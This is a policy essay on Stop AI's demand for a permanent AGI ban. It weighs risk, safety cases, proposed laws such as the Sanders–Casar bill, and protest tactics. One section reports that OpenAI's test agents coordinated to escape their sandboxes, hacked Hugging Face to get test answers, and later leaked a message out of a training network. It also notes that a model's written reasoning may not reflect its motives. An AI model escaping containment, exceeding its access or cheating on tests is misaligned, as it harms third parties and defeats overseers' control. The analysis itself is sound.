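Still, "no second attempt" is a reason to demand a very low risk, which is less than demanding certainty. Suppose extinction would be L times as bad as AGI's benefits would be good. On a simple weighing of risks, building AGI is worthwhile only if the chance of extinction is below

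1 / (1 + L)

If L is a million, the acceptable risk is about one in a million. It is zero only if L is infinite.

Treating extinction as infinitely bad would rule out both building AGI and not building it. AGI might one day prevent a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone, and no experiment can show that a world without AGI would stay safe forever. Stop AI could answer that humans have survived about 3,000 centuries without AGI, while AGI has no record at all. Laplace's formula then puts the chance of surviving the next century without AGI at 99.97%, and the chance of AGI getting through its first period safely at 50%. These numbers are crude, because nobody would be here to count the centuries if humans had died out, and nuclear weapons have existed for less than one of the 3,000. But it is reasonable to trust the familiar situation more than the new one.

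Stop AI can oppose building AGI today without treating extinction as infinitely bad. It cites a poll in which AI researchers put the chance of extinction at 19%. If that figure is right, someone weighing risks in the normal way would build AGI only if they thought extinction was less than about four times as bad as the benefits were good, and few people would accept that.

Showing that the risk is tiny would also be very hard. If n independent tests all succeed, statisticians can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. So it would take about three million successes, with no failures, to show that a risk is below one in a million. Regulators want an aircraft's chance of catastrophic failure to be below about one in a billion per flight hour, and a single aircraft would have to fly for more than 300,000 years to demonstrate this. Engineers instead calculate the figure from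 the failure rates of the parts and how the parts fit together.

Janků, Reddel and colleagues argue in *We have no science of safe AI* that AI developers can't yet do the same. They say methods from aviation and nuclear power are a useful start but not enough, because AI can work in many fields at once, may modify itself, and can cause failures that spread to other systems. They would base the safety standard on what an AI can do, whatever its owner uses it for. For example, they say a drone that can carry heavy loads should face strict scrutiny even if its owner only takes family photos with it. They mainly recommend that governments fund a science of safe AI. Yampolskiy is one of the four authors, which is surprising given that he puts the chance of extinction at 99.99%.

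### What developers offer as evidence

AI companies don't claim to have evidence that their systems will stay safe forever. In effect, they accept premise 2 and reject premise 1. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for its most dangerous models to "sufficiently minimize" the risks. Anthropic's 2025 policy, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, called for a case that the company had reduced the risks from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) to "acceptable levels".

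Developers increasingly want to present their evidence as a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines "safe enough" as posing no unacceptable risk. Neither definition includes permanent safety, and a change of context would require a new argument.

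Janků and colleagues describe four arguments that a safety case for AI can use, each of which comes into play when the one before it no longer holds:

- The AI is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- It might be able to, but the controls on it are strong enough to stop it.
- It could get past the controls, but people can trust it not to cause harm.
- It is far more powerful than people, but AI advisers with a good record say that it is safe.

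David Krueger, the professor who joined the crowd outside Anthropic in November 2026, proposed this sequence with three co-authors in 2024. The arguments get weaker as AI gets more capable. Tests can give good evidence that a weak model can't hack into a bank, but it is much harder to show that a model capable of doing so never will. The last argument leaves much the same problem, since someone has to show that the advisers are trustworthy too.

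OpenAI has acknowledged much of this difficulty. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any of the most advanced training runs continues. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but the company calls that an "aspirational north star". It says that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". That complexity is the weak point in the induction formulas, because tests on one model may not carry over to the next.

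OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, requires a model to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Before staff can use a model, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get round security restrictions, and replays records of past programming work to see how it behaves. OpenAI says it may stop training or withhold the model if the evidence falls short. During research, it relies mainly on isolating and monitoring models, because it can't yet count on alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) alone to prevent harm.

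Part of the monitoring is reading the reasoning that a model writes down as it works. A model is easier to catch cheating if it writes out its plan. However, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has warned that this reasoning does not always accurately reflect a model's motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

This evidence sometimes changes what companies do. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment", according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Anthropic decided against a pause for its own models. It pointed to a 186-page risk report and said that it did not have to pause as long as its safeguards held, The Next Web reported.

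Each company judges its own evidence and profits from a favourable verdict, which is an obvious weakness. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In November, OpenAI began letting four outside organisations assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from within the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. That should make the evidence more trustworthy, but the assessors will still be studying today's models rather than AGI.

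### The July 2026 escape

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with reduced safeguards to see the full risk. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

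The agents were trying to cheat on the test. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated, and *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox (an isolated computing environment), worked together through a message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face to get the answers. The message board was really an internal service for managing software components. 日本時事新聞 reported that the agents left files there for one another and also reached the internet through it.

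OpenAI had missed warnings. One of its teams noticed an agent using a message board in late May, according to Jackson and Ford. California later sued OpenAI over the attack. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI found out it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

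The escape is good evidence against relying on past tests. In Wrinch and Jeffreys' formula, one failure cuts the probability of "always safe" to zero, which rules out the claim that OpenAI's old sandboxes would always hold. OpenAI rebuilt them, but a rebuilt sandbox is a new system, so its count of safe periods restarts at zero. Containment failed again on 20 September, when an agent in training got a message out to an outside chatbot through a badly configured part of the network. OpenAI's monitoring had improved a great deal and detected this within 15 minutes, and staff stopped the work about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

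The July escape is much weaker evidence that nobody could ever contain AGI. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a flawed testing environment and poor oversight. If that is right, a more careful company could have prevented it. Stop AI could reply that companies in a race will always be careless, but laws can change the incentives that make them so. Sam Altman has also said that OpenAI's unreleased models show "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This is a good reason not to build anything much more powerful now, but it is little evidence of what researchers might be able to build safely in a hundred years.

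OpenAI also got a second attempt at containment. The agents were trying to get test answers and could not stop people from shutting them down, so the company could investigate and rebuild. Containment of an AI capable of killing everyone would have to work the first time, and developers may not know beforehand which model will be the first with that capability.

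## Why "never" and not "until it is proved safe"?

If developers proved that AGI would stay safe forever, Stop AI would lose its main argument but still have others. In its proposal, Stop AI writes that "human thought should always remain at the forefront of intelligence". It adds that AGI would take most jobs, that many people who enjoyed their work would lose their purpose in life, and that AGI could permanently destroy democracy.

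A proof of safety would not address any of these concerns. By "safe", Stop AI means that AGI would never want something that leads to human extinction. An AGI that was safe by this definition could still do an accountant's work for less than an accountant's wage, and a dictator could still order it to watch his critics. But a concern that remains after a proof of safety does not necessarily justify a permanent ban.

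Losing a job is a disaster mainly because people live on their wages. If a government could share out what AGI produced, and people trusted it to go on doing so, much of this objection would disappear. That part of the objection supports a ban only until such a scheme exists. Purpose is harder to replace than money. Many retired people find it without paid work, but often by helping someone who needs them, and an AGI might give that help better than they could. People might still adapt, and evidence could show whether they had.

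The worry about democracy is that rulers who need no workers or soldiers have less reason to listen to voters. Better institutions might prevent this, but no experiment could show that they would work forever. Stop AI could therefore make the same argument about missing evidence for democracy as it does for safety.

Only the rule about human thought is permanent by nature, because AGI as Stop AI defines it would break that rule as soon as anyone built it, whatever anyone discovered later. The group gives no argument for the rule beyond "we believe". One objection is that people still enjoy chess, even though computers overtook the best human players in the 1990s. A supporter could reply that losing the lead in one game is very different from losing it in every field at once, including politics and science.

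Wynd Kaufmyn, the retired teacher jailed for the group's 2025 blockade, raises a different kind of objection. Speaking from jail in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, she warned that AI may kill everyone, but she said more about surveillance, the war in Gaza, lost jobs and suicides. Those complaints are about AI that already exists, so neither proving AGI safe nor banning AGI alone would address them.

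### How other bans would end

The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 is the best-known call for a conditional ban. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The second condition would let the public refuse superintelligence for Stop AI's other reasons, even if scientists agreed that it was safe. For example, most people might think that it would leave them with nothing useful to do.

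"Not lifted before" also leaves open whether to lift the ban once both conditions hold, which probably helped the Future of Life Institute recruit people who disagree about that. Yoshua Bengio wants researchers to work out how to "safely advance toward superintelligence". Stuart Russell denied that the proposal was a ban "in the usual sense" and said it simply required adequate safety measures. But the actor Stephen Fry said that superintelligence would by definition be a power people could neither understand nor control. If he is right, nobody could ever meet the first condition.

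Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on other advanced AI. He and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced both proposals on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office. They introduced the bill on 23 September.

The definition changed between the early summary and the bill. The summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* by Sanders and Casar, included systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which would have covered AGI. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill itself covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or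 disempowerment of humanity. An AI that only equalled people would not meet the first of these criteria, but Stop AI's proposal defines AGI as better than any one human across all domains, which would meet it. So the bill would permanently ban everything that the proposal calls AGI, under a different name.

The ban proposed by Sanders and Casar would also cover much less capable systems. It would apply to any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Any one of the six listed characteristics would be enough. They include the abilities to deceive people, to modify the system's own functions and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

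The bill would also ban AI that can automate AI research or greatly speed it up. Its sponsors have said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) pointed out that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw AI that companies already have. Reason is a libertarian magazine and dislikes the bill, but this reading seems right. OpenAI's Astra might well be illegal even if it falls far short of superintelligence. Stop AI set its own limit at GPT-4 for much the same reason.

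The pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, the same threshold as Stop AI's first compute cap. Stop AI would destroy those systems. Under the bill, companies could resume work once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, as Stan reported. Each company would also need a charter from the department.

People who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what Sanders and Casar call "the corporate death penalty". They compare these penalties to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. The criminal penalties would cover reckless as well as deliberate violations, according to Reason.

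Sanders and Casar have said when the pause would end, but they have given no condition for ending the ban, which would "permanently prohibit" superintelligence, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Their main reason for the ban is that superintelligence can't be controlled. In the September announcement, Sanders spoke of systems "that humanity cannot fully control", and Casar of AI "too powerful to control". That reason would no longer apply if someone learned how to control superintelligence. One supporter, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, told Cappelletti's news agency in a statement that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which is a weaker claim than that the ban should be permanent.

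The bill, S. 5493, has little chance of becoming law. Republicans control Congress, President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of AI, and the bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement for the next Congress, which he thought might win some Republican support. He said it should apply "until we have better control on the situation", so his fallback is a conditional ban. Sanders has also proposed a conditional measure before. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), proposed in March, would halt the building of data centres "until legislation is enacted" to protect the public from AI.

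ControlAI, an advocacy group that briefs lawmakers, wants governments to "criminalize the creation of superintelligence". Connor Leahy, its US executive director, told Democracy Now! that this should work like the law against building a nuclear bomb, and he gave no end date. The comparison supports "never" less than it seems to, because that law stops private companies while several governments keep nuclear bombs. Leahy also wants to stop foreign adversaries "or anyone else" from building superintelligence.

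On 12 November, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, 2026). The four nonprofits are asking a San Francisco court for an injunction, an order to stop developing advanced AI, under California's law against unfair business practices.

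The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* says that "Defendants must be stopped." It argues that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent further harm and that there is "no reliable method to control their AI systems". Those claims are about the present, so a company that found a reliable method could answer them. California courts can also change or end an injunction when the facts behind it change, so even a complete victory might not be permanent.

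In September, the Alliance for Secure AI declined to endorse Sanders's ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told Roll Call that "a more measured approach" was necessary. Seven weeks later, the group was suing five of the biggest AI developers.

| Who | What they want to stop | Operative words | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop AI | AGI, and any model as capable as GPT-4 | "permanently ban" | Nothing |
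| Future of Life Institute | Superintelligence | "not lifted before" | Scientific consensus and public buy-in, at the earliest |
| Sanders and Casar: the ban | Superintelligence | "permanently ban" | No condition given |
| Sanders and Casar: the pause | Systems trained with 10^25 operations or more | "temporarily pause" | A working department with clear rules |
| ControlAI | Superintelligence | "criminalize the creation" | No condition given |
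| Four nonprofits | Advanced AI at five companies | "must be stopped" | A court could end it if the facts changed |

### The case for a ban without conditions

A conditional ban requires someone to judge whether developers have met the condition. Many of the people best able to judge whether AGI is safe work, or hope to work, for the companies that want to build it. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each made a conditional promise of their own, to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, but Sanders's office complained in September that none of them had taken "meaningful steps to back up these words". OpenAI paused later that month and decided for itself when to end the pause.

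Even an honest judge would have a problem, because companies could keep applying. A refusal lasts only until the next application, whereas approving an AGI that kills everyone is final. If the judge wrongly approves a dangerous system with probability e each time, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrong approval in k applications is

1 − (1 − e)^k

With an error rate of 5%, this reaches 64% after 20 applications.

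A condition also gives companies a reason to race. Each would want to be ready first when the ban lifted, so they would keep their staff, chips and half-finished models together while they waited. *Automation and Its Discontents*, a paper by Sterri and Skjelbred in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, describes a similar danger with a ban on deploying AI. Investors could go on funding research while they tried to get round the ban or turn the public against it. Once it ended, much more powerful systems would arrive all at once, without having been tested gradually in the real world. If nobody expected the ban to end, this research would be a much worse investment.

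These are good arguments against a weak condition, but they might not apply to a stronger one. A company would find it much harder to capture a "broad scientific consensus" than to capture a single regulator. A race to meet a safety condition could also be useful if the condition measured safety and not just paperwork, since companies would have to spend money on safety research.

Lobbyists could also ask every new Congress to repeal a permanent ban. If each of the next 20 Congresses had a 5% chance of repealing it, the ban would have only a 36% chance of lasting 40 years. Congress might repeal it for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a recession or a war.

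### What "never" would cost

People may learn something that makes AGI worth building. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when better information is expected, delaying an irreversible project, such as felling an ancient forest, can be the better choice even if its expected benefits exceed its costs. Building AGI that might kill everyone is an extreme case of an irreversible project, so option value is a reason to ban it now. It is also a reason to keep a way to lift the ban, so that people can act on what they learn.

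How much the option is worth depends on the judge. Suppose there is a chance q that safe AGI is possible. If it is possible, the judge approves it. If not, the judge approves a deadly one by mistake with probability e. Suppose also that extinction would be L times as bad as safe AGI would be good. Then a ban that the judge can lift is better than a permanent one only if

e < q / ((1 − q) × L)

With a 10% chance that safe AGI is possible, the largest acceptable error rate is:

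| Extinction is worse than safe AGI is good by a factor of | Largest acceptable error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 in 90 |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 9,000 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 9 million |

No committee is wrong as rarely as once in nine million decisions, so people who weigh extinction as heavily as in the last row have a sound reason to prefer "never", even if they think safe AGI may be possible. People who believe human thought must always lead would consider even safe AGI a loss, so they see no reason to keep the option open.

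But AGI might also protect people from other dangers, such as an engineered pandemic. If safe AGI lowered the risk of extinction from other causes by one percentage point, the limit in this example would never fall below about 1 in 900, however bad extinction was, because building AGI and banning it would both carry a risk of extinction. This is the best argument against a permanent ban, because it applies even if people care about little except survival. Stop AI could reply that AI may add to these dangers. Sanders's office points out that people have already used AI to create new viruses. Specialised tools might also give much of the same protection, for example by speeding up the design of vaccines.

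A ban would also delay or prevent AGI's ordinary benefits. About 60 million people die every year. If safe AGI could prevent one in a hundred of these deaths, a 20-year ban would lead to 12 million more deaths, and a permanent ban would add 600,000 every year after that. Specialised tools might save many of these people without AGI. The Future of Life Institute wants AI that solves particular problems in health and energy, and Casar told reporters that he was excited about "medical breakthroughs". A permanent ban would still give up the benefits that only AGI could provide, and nobody knows how large those are.

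Other countries are another difficulty. If the United States kept its ban while China built AGI, Americans might want their own AGI for defence. Only a conditional ban could allow for this. Stop AI plans to win in the United States first, because the leading companies are there, and then to help people in China and Russia resist their governments peacefully. It says its members should be prepared to die in that resistance, but also that it is still looking for contacts in both countries. Sanders and Casar's plan to rely on international agreements and export controls is more realistic, though Trump told the United Nations the day before they introduced their bill that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call.

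### What "permanent" can mean in law

Any later Congress could repeal an ordinary law. A constitutional amendment is harder to undo, because repeal takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Even so, Americans repealed the Eighteenth Amendment, which banned alcohol and had no expiry date, less than 14 years after it took effect.

Treaties are not final either. The Chemical Weapons Convention has unlimited duration, but any member may leave on 90 days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. None has done so. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar clause. North Korea announced its withdrawal from that treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later.

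The ban on mining in Antarctica lies between "never" and "until". Countries agreed to it in 1991 without an end date. From 2048 some of them will be able to call a conference to review it, but they can lift it only under the strict condition that binding rules on mining are in force.

Making a ban on AGI permanent would mostly determine who could lift it and how. Under a conditional ban, a regulator might decide that developers had met the condition, and work could resume without a vote. Under a permanent ban, those who wanted AGI would have to win a majority in Congress. In a democracy, that is fairly close to the Future of Life Institute's demand for public buy-in, but the institute also demands scientific consensus.

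### Winning a ban and keeping it

A ban would last only as long as enough people wanted it, because later lawmakers can always undo it. Sterri and Skjelbred argue that enforcing one would take lasting political urgency or a moral consensus that advanced AI is deeply dangerous. Three other philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, had suggested using AI accidents as warning shots to win support. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt this would work, because companies can dismiss a small accident as a glitch, a very large one may come too late, and an AI that hides its aims until it is powerful may give no warning at all.

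They would rather use anger about lost jobs. Unemployment is harder to explain away, and it would bring in unions and small businesses that have little interest in AI safety. Workers might also press for a ban in many countries at once. But the job losses would have to come quickly, because if they came slowly, people might blame themselves for not keeping up, and governments could placate them with small concessions.

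For this reason, Sterri and Skjelbred think campaigners may at first have to allow rapid automation, or even speed it up. They admit this is ethically dubious and could bring authoritarians to power. It would also be an awkward plan for Stop AI, which wants every profession to be able to vote AI out now. By Sterri and Skjelbred's reasoning, protecting workers early would weaken the backlash that could win a ban.

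Sterri and Skjelbred's argument suggests why Stop AI's other reasons could help keep a ban in place. A ban that worked would prevent the accidents that keep people afraid of AI, and after 30 years without them many voters might no longer see why it was needed. Workers would still have wages to protect. But even Sterri and Skjelbred do not call for a permanent ban. They count temporary bans as bans, and write that reliable ways to align or control AI would be "much more desirable than a blanket ban". In their best case, unions let safety research continue until governments can safely lift the ban.

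Polls give little idea of how many people want a permanent ban. In the poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its statement, 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The poll doesn't show how many of them would still object after that. In the same poll, 73% wanted robust regulation and only 5% supported the present unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This doesn't follow, because the other 95% could include people who have no opinion or who would be happy with a regulated race.

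The polls that Stop AI cites also don't distinguish support for a permanent ban from support for a temporary one. Besides the 63% who wanted regulators to prevent superintelligence, 67% told the AI Policy Institute in September 2023 that they wanted to restrict how powerful models can become, even at the risk of falling behind China. Someone who wanted a ten-year ban could have said yes to both. To find out who supports "never", a pollster would have to ask whether people would still want a ban if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe.

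## Why does Stop AI block doors, and does the evidence support it?

Stop AI blocks doors to get attention, which it hopes will eventually bring millions of Americans into peaceful protest. The research behind this plan is about people who overthrew governments or drove out occupying armies, so it is weak evidence that the plan would work for a small group that wants a democracy to pass a law.

### The plan

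In its proposal, Stop AI calls its plan "very simple". Together with the group's announcements, it comes to four steps:

1. Members block the entrances of AI companies until police arrest them.
2. The arrests and trials draw public attention to the danger of AGI.
3. People who hear about the danger join in, until 3.5% of the population is protesting peacefully.
4. The government gives in and bans AGI.

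Stop AI also suggests a much quicker route in the same document, claiming that a small group could stop AGI "very easily" by repeatedly barricading AI offices and data centres. This would work without public support if the doors stayed shut. But programmers can work from home, and a model can go on training in a distant data centre while protesters sit outside an office. Remmelt Ellen, the group's adviser, expected less from the blockades than his colleagues did. He hoped that a few people could be a persistent nuisance to OpenAI and get the public's attention. After that, many communities would have to work together to restrict the data, labour and hardware that AI companies use.

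Stop AI took its ideas mainly from two academics and a British protest group. Its members consulted the work of Gene Sharp, an American political scientist who in 1973 listed 198 methods of nonviolent action, including sit-ins, "nonviolent obstruction" and "seeking imprisonment". The 3.5% target comes from Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard, who found that governments almost never survived once that share of the population had joined a protest. As evidence that blockades work in a democracy, Stop AI points to Just Stop Oil, a climate group that blocked British roads to stop new oil and gas projects.

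Sharp's theory fits small blockades poorly. He argued that rulers depend on the cooperation of the people they rule, and fall when enough people withdraw it. OpenAI depends on its engineers, chip suppliers, investors and customers, and a few people sitting at its gate withdraw nothing it needs. Matthew Hall, who became Stop AI's leader in 2025, has suggested a global general strike, which fits the theory much better. He would like to hold it before AI has replaced so many workers that employers no longer mind a strike.

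### From OpenAI's gate to City Hall

The blockades began in September 2024. According to a trial notice from Stop AI, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter faced charges for blocking the road outside one OpenAI office on 12 September and the entrance to another on 24 September.

The group then announced a sit-in at the same entrance for noon on Monday 21 October. The two founders planned to block the gate until police arrested them, and to return after each release until a court held them in jail to await trial. At trial, they would argue that they had acted to prevent a greater harm.

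The sit-in led to another charge, but the founders don't seem to have kept returning as planned. The trial notice lists no blockade after 21 October. On 10 January 2025 Stop AI held what it advertised as a "legal protest", with signs and no blocking, and 18 people signed up. Golden Gate Xpress' *Protesters gather against OpenAI, show support for Suchir Balaji* reports that about 35 people protested outside OpenAI's building in Mission Bay in February. They also wanted a federal investigation into the death of Balaji, a researcher who had accused OpenAI of breaking copyright law. The city's medical examiner had ruled his death a suicide.

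On Saturday, 22 February 2025, Stop AI members chained OpenAI's front doors shut. KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* reported that the offices were closed, so the blockade can't have delayed much work. It did bring publicity. Reichstadter told KQED that the blockades had "gotten attention around the world" and were the reason someone served Sam Altman with a subpoena.

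Reichstadter's best-known action was a hunger strike, not a blockade. He began it on 1 September 2025 near an entrance to Anthropic's headquarters, where he set up a folding chair and a chalkboard. Morgan reports that he took only vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days. He called on Anthropic's managers, directors and employees to stop their "reckless actions" immediately and help repair the harm they had done. Within days Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. Several news outlets covered the strikes, but neither company responded.

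By late 2025 Stop AI was also protesting every month, according to KALW (2025). Its last public event of that year, "A Vigil for Humanity", was at San Francisco's City Hall instead of an AI company. Members held lanterns and prayed for every human life, including the lives of people who work at AI companies. They called those lives sacred, which is a moral reason for nonviolence, whereas the proposal had mostly given the practical reason that violence would not work. A practical reason is less secure, because someone can decide that peaceful methods don't work either, as Kirchner reportedly did that November.

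Wynd Kaufmyn explained the move to City Hall in 2026, after her conviction for the February blockade. She said of the city's legislators that "they're the ones that need to stop those companies", according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Mandelman, the president of the city's legislature, the Board of Supervisors, knew Kaufmyn from City College of San Francisco, where she had taught and organised for the union while he sat on the college's board. A judge had just ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, which gave her another reason to protest elsewhere, but she said the shift had started before the order.

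City Hall is a more logical target than OpenAI, because Stop AI wants a law and OpenAI can't pass one. San Francisco's supervisors can't ban AGI across the country either, but a small group has a much better chance of meeting them than of meeting congressional leaders. The shift to City Hall is only partial, though, since Reichstadter was back to blocking doors at Anthropic in November 2026.

### What Chenoweth's research covers

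Chenoweth began this research in 2006 believing that only violence had achieved major political change, according to Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social, political change* (2019). Chenoweth and another political scientist, Maria Stephan, then collected data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Their paper *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008) reported that major nonviolent campaigns had succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 26% for violent ones.

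They gave several reasons for the difference. More people are willing to join a peaceful campaign. Attacks on peaceful protesters often turn the public against the government. Soldiers and officials are also more likely to change sides if nobody is trying to kill them.

Stop AI concludes that nonviolence is twice as effective at winning "high level political demands". This claim goes well beyond the data, because every campaign studied aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence for a territory, and none was trying to get a democratic government to regulate an industry. Matthews (2020), a member of Extinction Rebellion who wanted it to choose better tactics, accused the movement of the same mistake in *Social movements and the (mis)use of research*. Some Extinction Rebellion members now mentor Stop AI.

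Stop AI partly anticipates the objection by saying that the American government is tyrannical too, because it refuses to protect people from AI. But calling a government tyrannical doesn't make it vulnerable in the way a dictatorship is. A dictator may fall when his soldiers refuse to shoot at a crowd, but an American president can ignore a protest against AI without needing soldiers to shoot anyone, and voters who object can replace him at the next election.

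Comparing violent with nonviolent campaigns also doesn't help decide whether to block doors. A lawful march and an illegal sit-in are both nonviolent, so the 53% figure is no reason to choose one over the other. Nor can the study show that sit-ins work better than lobbying, because Stephan and Chenoweth define nonviolent struggle as action outside traditional political channels. Their result is a good reason for Stop AI not to use violence, but PauseAI and ControlAI don't use it either.

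The 53% also doesn't apply to a group that is just starting. The study looked only at major campaigns, and most small groups never become one, so using the figure to predict Stop AI's chances would overstate them.

### The 3.5% rule

Chenoweth later used the same data to find the 3.5% rule and presented it in a talk in 2013. According to Commons Library, a collection of resources for activists, the figure refers to the people at a single peak event, such as a mass demonstration, not everyone who takes part over the years. Activists have embraced the rule. One American organiser called it "kind of a golden rule", according to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025).

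Chenoweth was more cautious in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2020), writing that the figure describes past movements and is "not necessarily a prescriptive one". An uprising in Bahrain failed decisively even though more than 6% of the population took part at its peak, and most successful movements never reached 3.5%.

Chenoweth has also warned that the rule may not apply to movements with other kinds of goals, and that nobody knows whether it will hold once people deliberately aim for it. In the past, a huge crowd usually meant that a movement had spent years organising and had the sympathy of many people who stayed at home. A group that found a quick way to fill the streets might not have that wider support.

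The 2019 protests in Hong Kong are a more recent warning. By the organisers' count, two million people joined one march. The New European's *The 3.5% rule needs protesting* points out that this was more than a quarter of the population. The protesters got the government to withdraw the extradition bill that had started the protests, but they did not get full democracy, and Beijing imposed a harsh security law the next year.

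Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, found that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions had succeeded since 2010, compared with 65% in the 1990s. One reason may be that campaigns have become smaller. At its peak, the average campaign drew 2.7% of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3% after 2010. Chenoweth also thinks that recent movements rely too much on demonstrations and neglect general strikes and mass civil disobedience. Stop AI could take some encouragement from that, but its civil disobedience would need mass participation.

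The best American precedent for Stop AI's target is probably the first Earth Day, in April 1970. About 20 million people took part, roughly a tenth of the population, and Congress passed a strong Clean Air Act that December. But a senator proposed Earth Day, and most of it was lawful rallies and classes, so it supports drawing a big crowd but not blocking doors.

### Could Stop AI get 12 million people?

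In the United States, 3.5% of the population is about 12 million people. The "No Kings" demonstrations against President Trump in October 2025 were among the largest in American history, and their organisers counted nearly 7 million people, or about 2% of the population. About 20 people were in the crowd outside City Hall when Kaufmyn announced her jail sentence.

To grow from 20 people to 12 million, a movement has to double about 19 times. Kaufmyn told reporters in November 2025 that there was a credible risk of extinction "within the next one to three years". Stop AI would have to double every 19 days to reach 12 million in one year, or every eight weeks to reach it in three. If it doubled once a year, which would be impressive for most organisations, it would need 19 years.

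The group's own crowds have not grown like this, or perhaps at all. About 35 people came to OpenAI in February 2025, more than came to City Hall in 2026. The wider movement has drawn larger crowds, with hundreds at a joint march in July 2026 and more than 100 people at Anthropic that November. But Gazetteer SF found that Stop AI had struggled to win support in San Francisco despite growing public anger about data centres. The blockades and the hunger strike got attention, and the hunger strike inspired a few others, but there is little sign that the attention is bringing in large numbers of recruits.

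Activists can easily mistake attention for success. Matthews describes research by the sociologist Sarah Soule on American students in the 1980s who built replicas of South African shantytowns to pressure their colleges to sell investments linked to apartheid. The tactic spread quickly because it got into the news and looked effective, but colleges with shantytowns sold their investments more slowly than colleges without them. Students may have built shantytowns where administrators were most stubborn, so this doesn't prove that the tactic backfired, but it shows that a tactic can spread without getting results.

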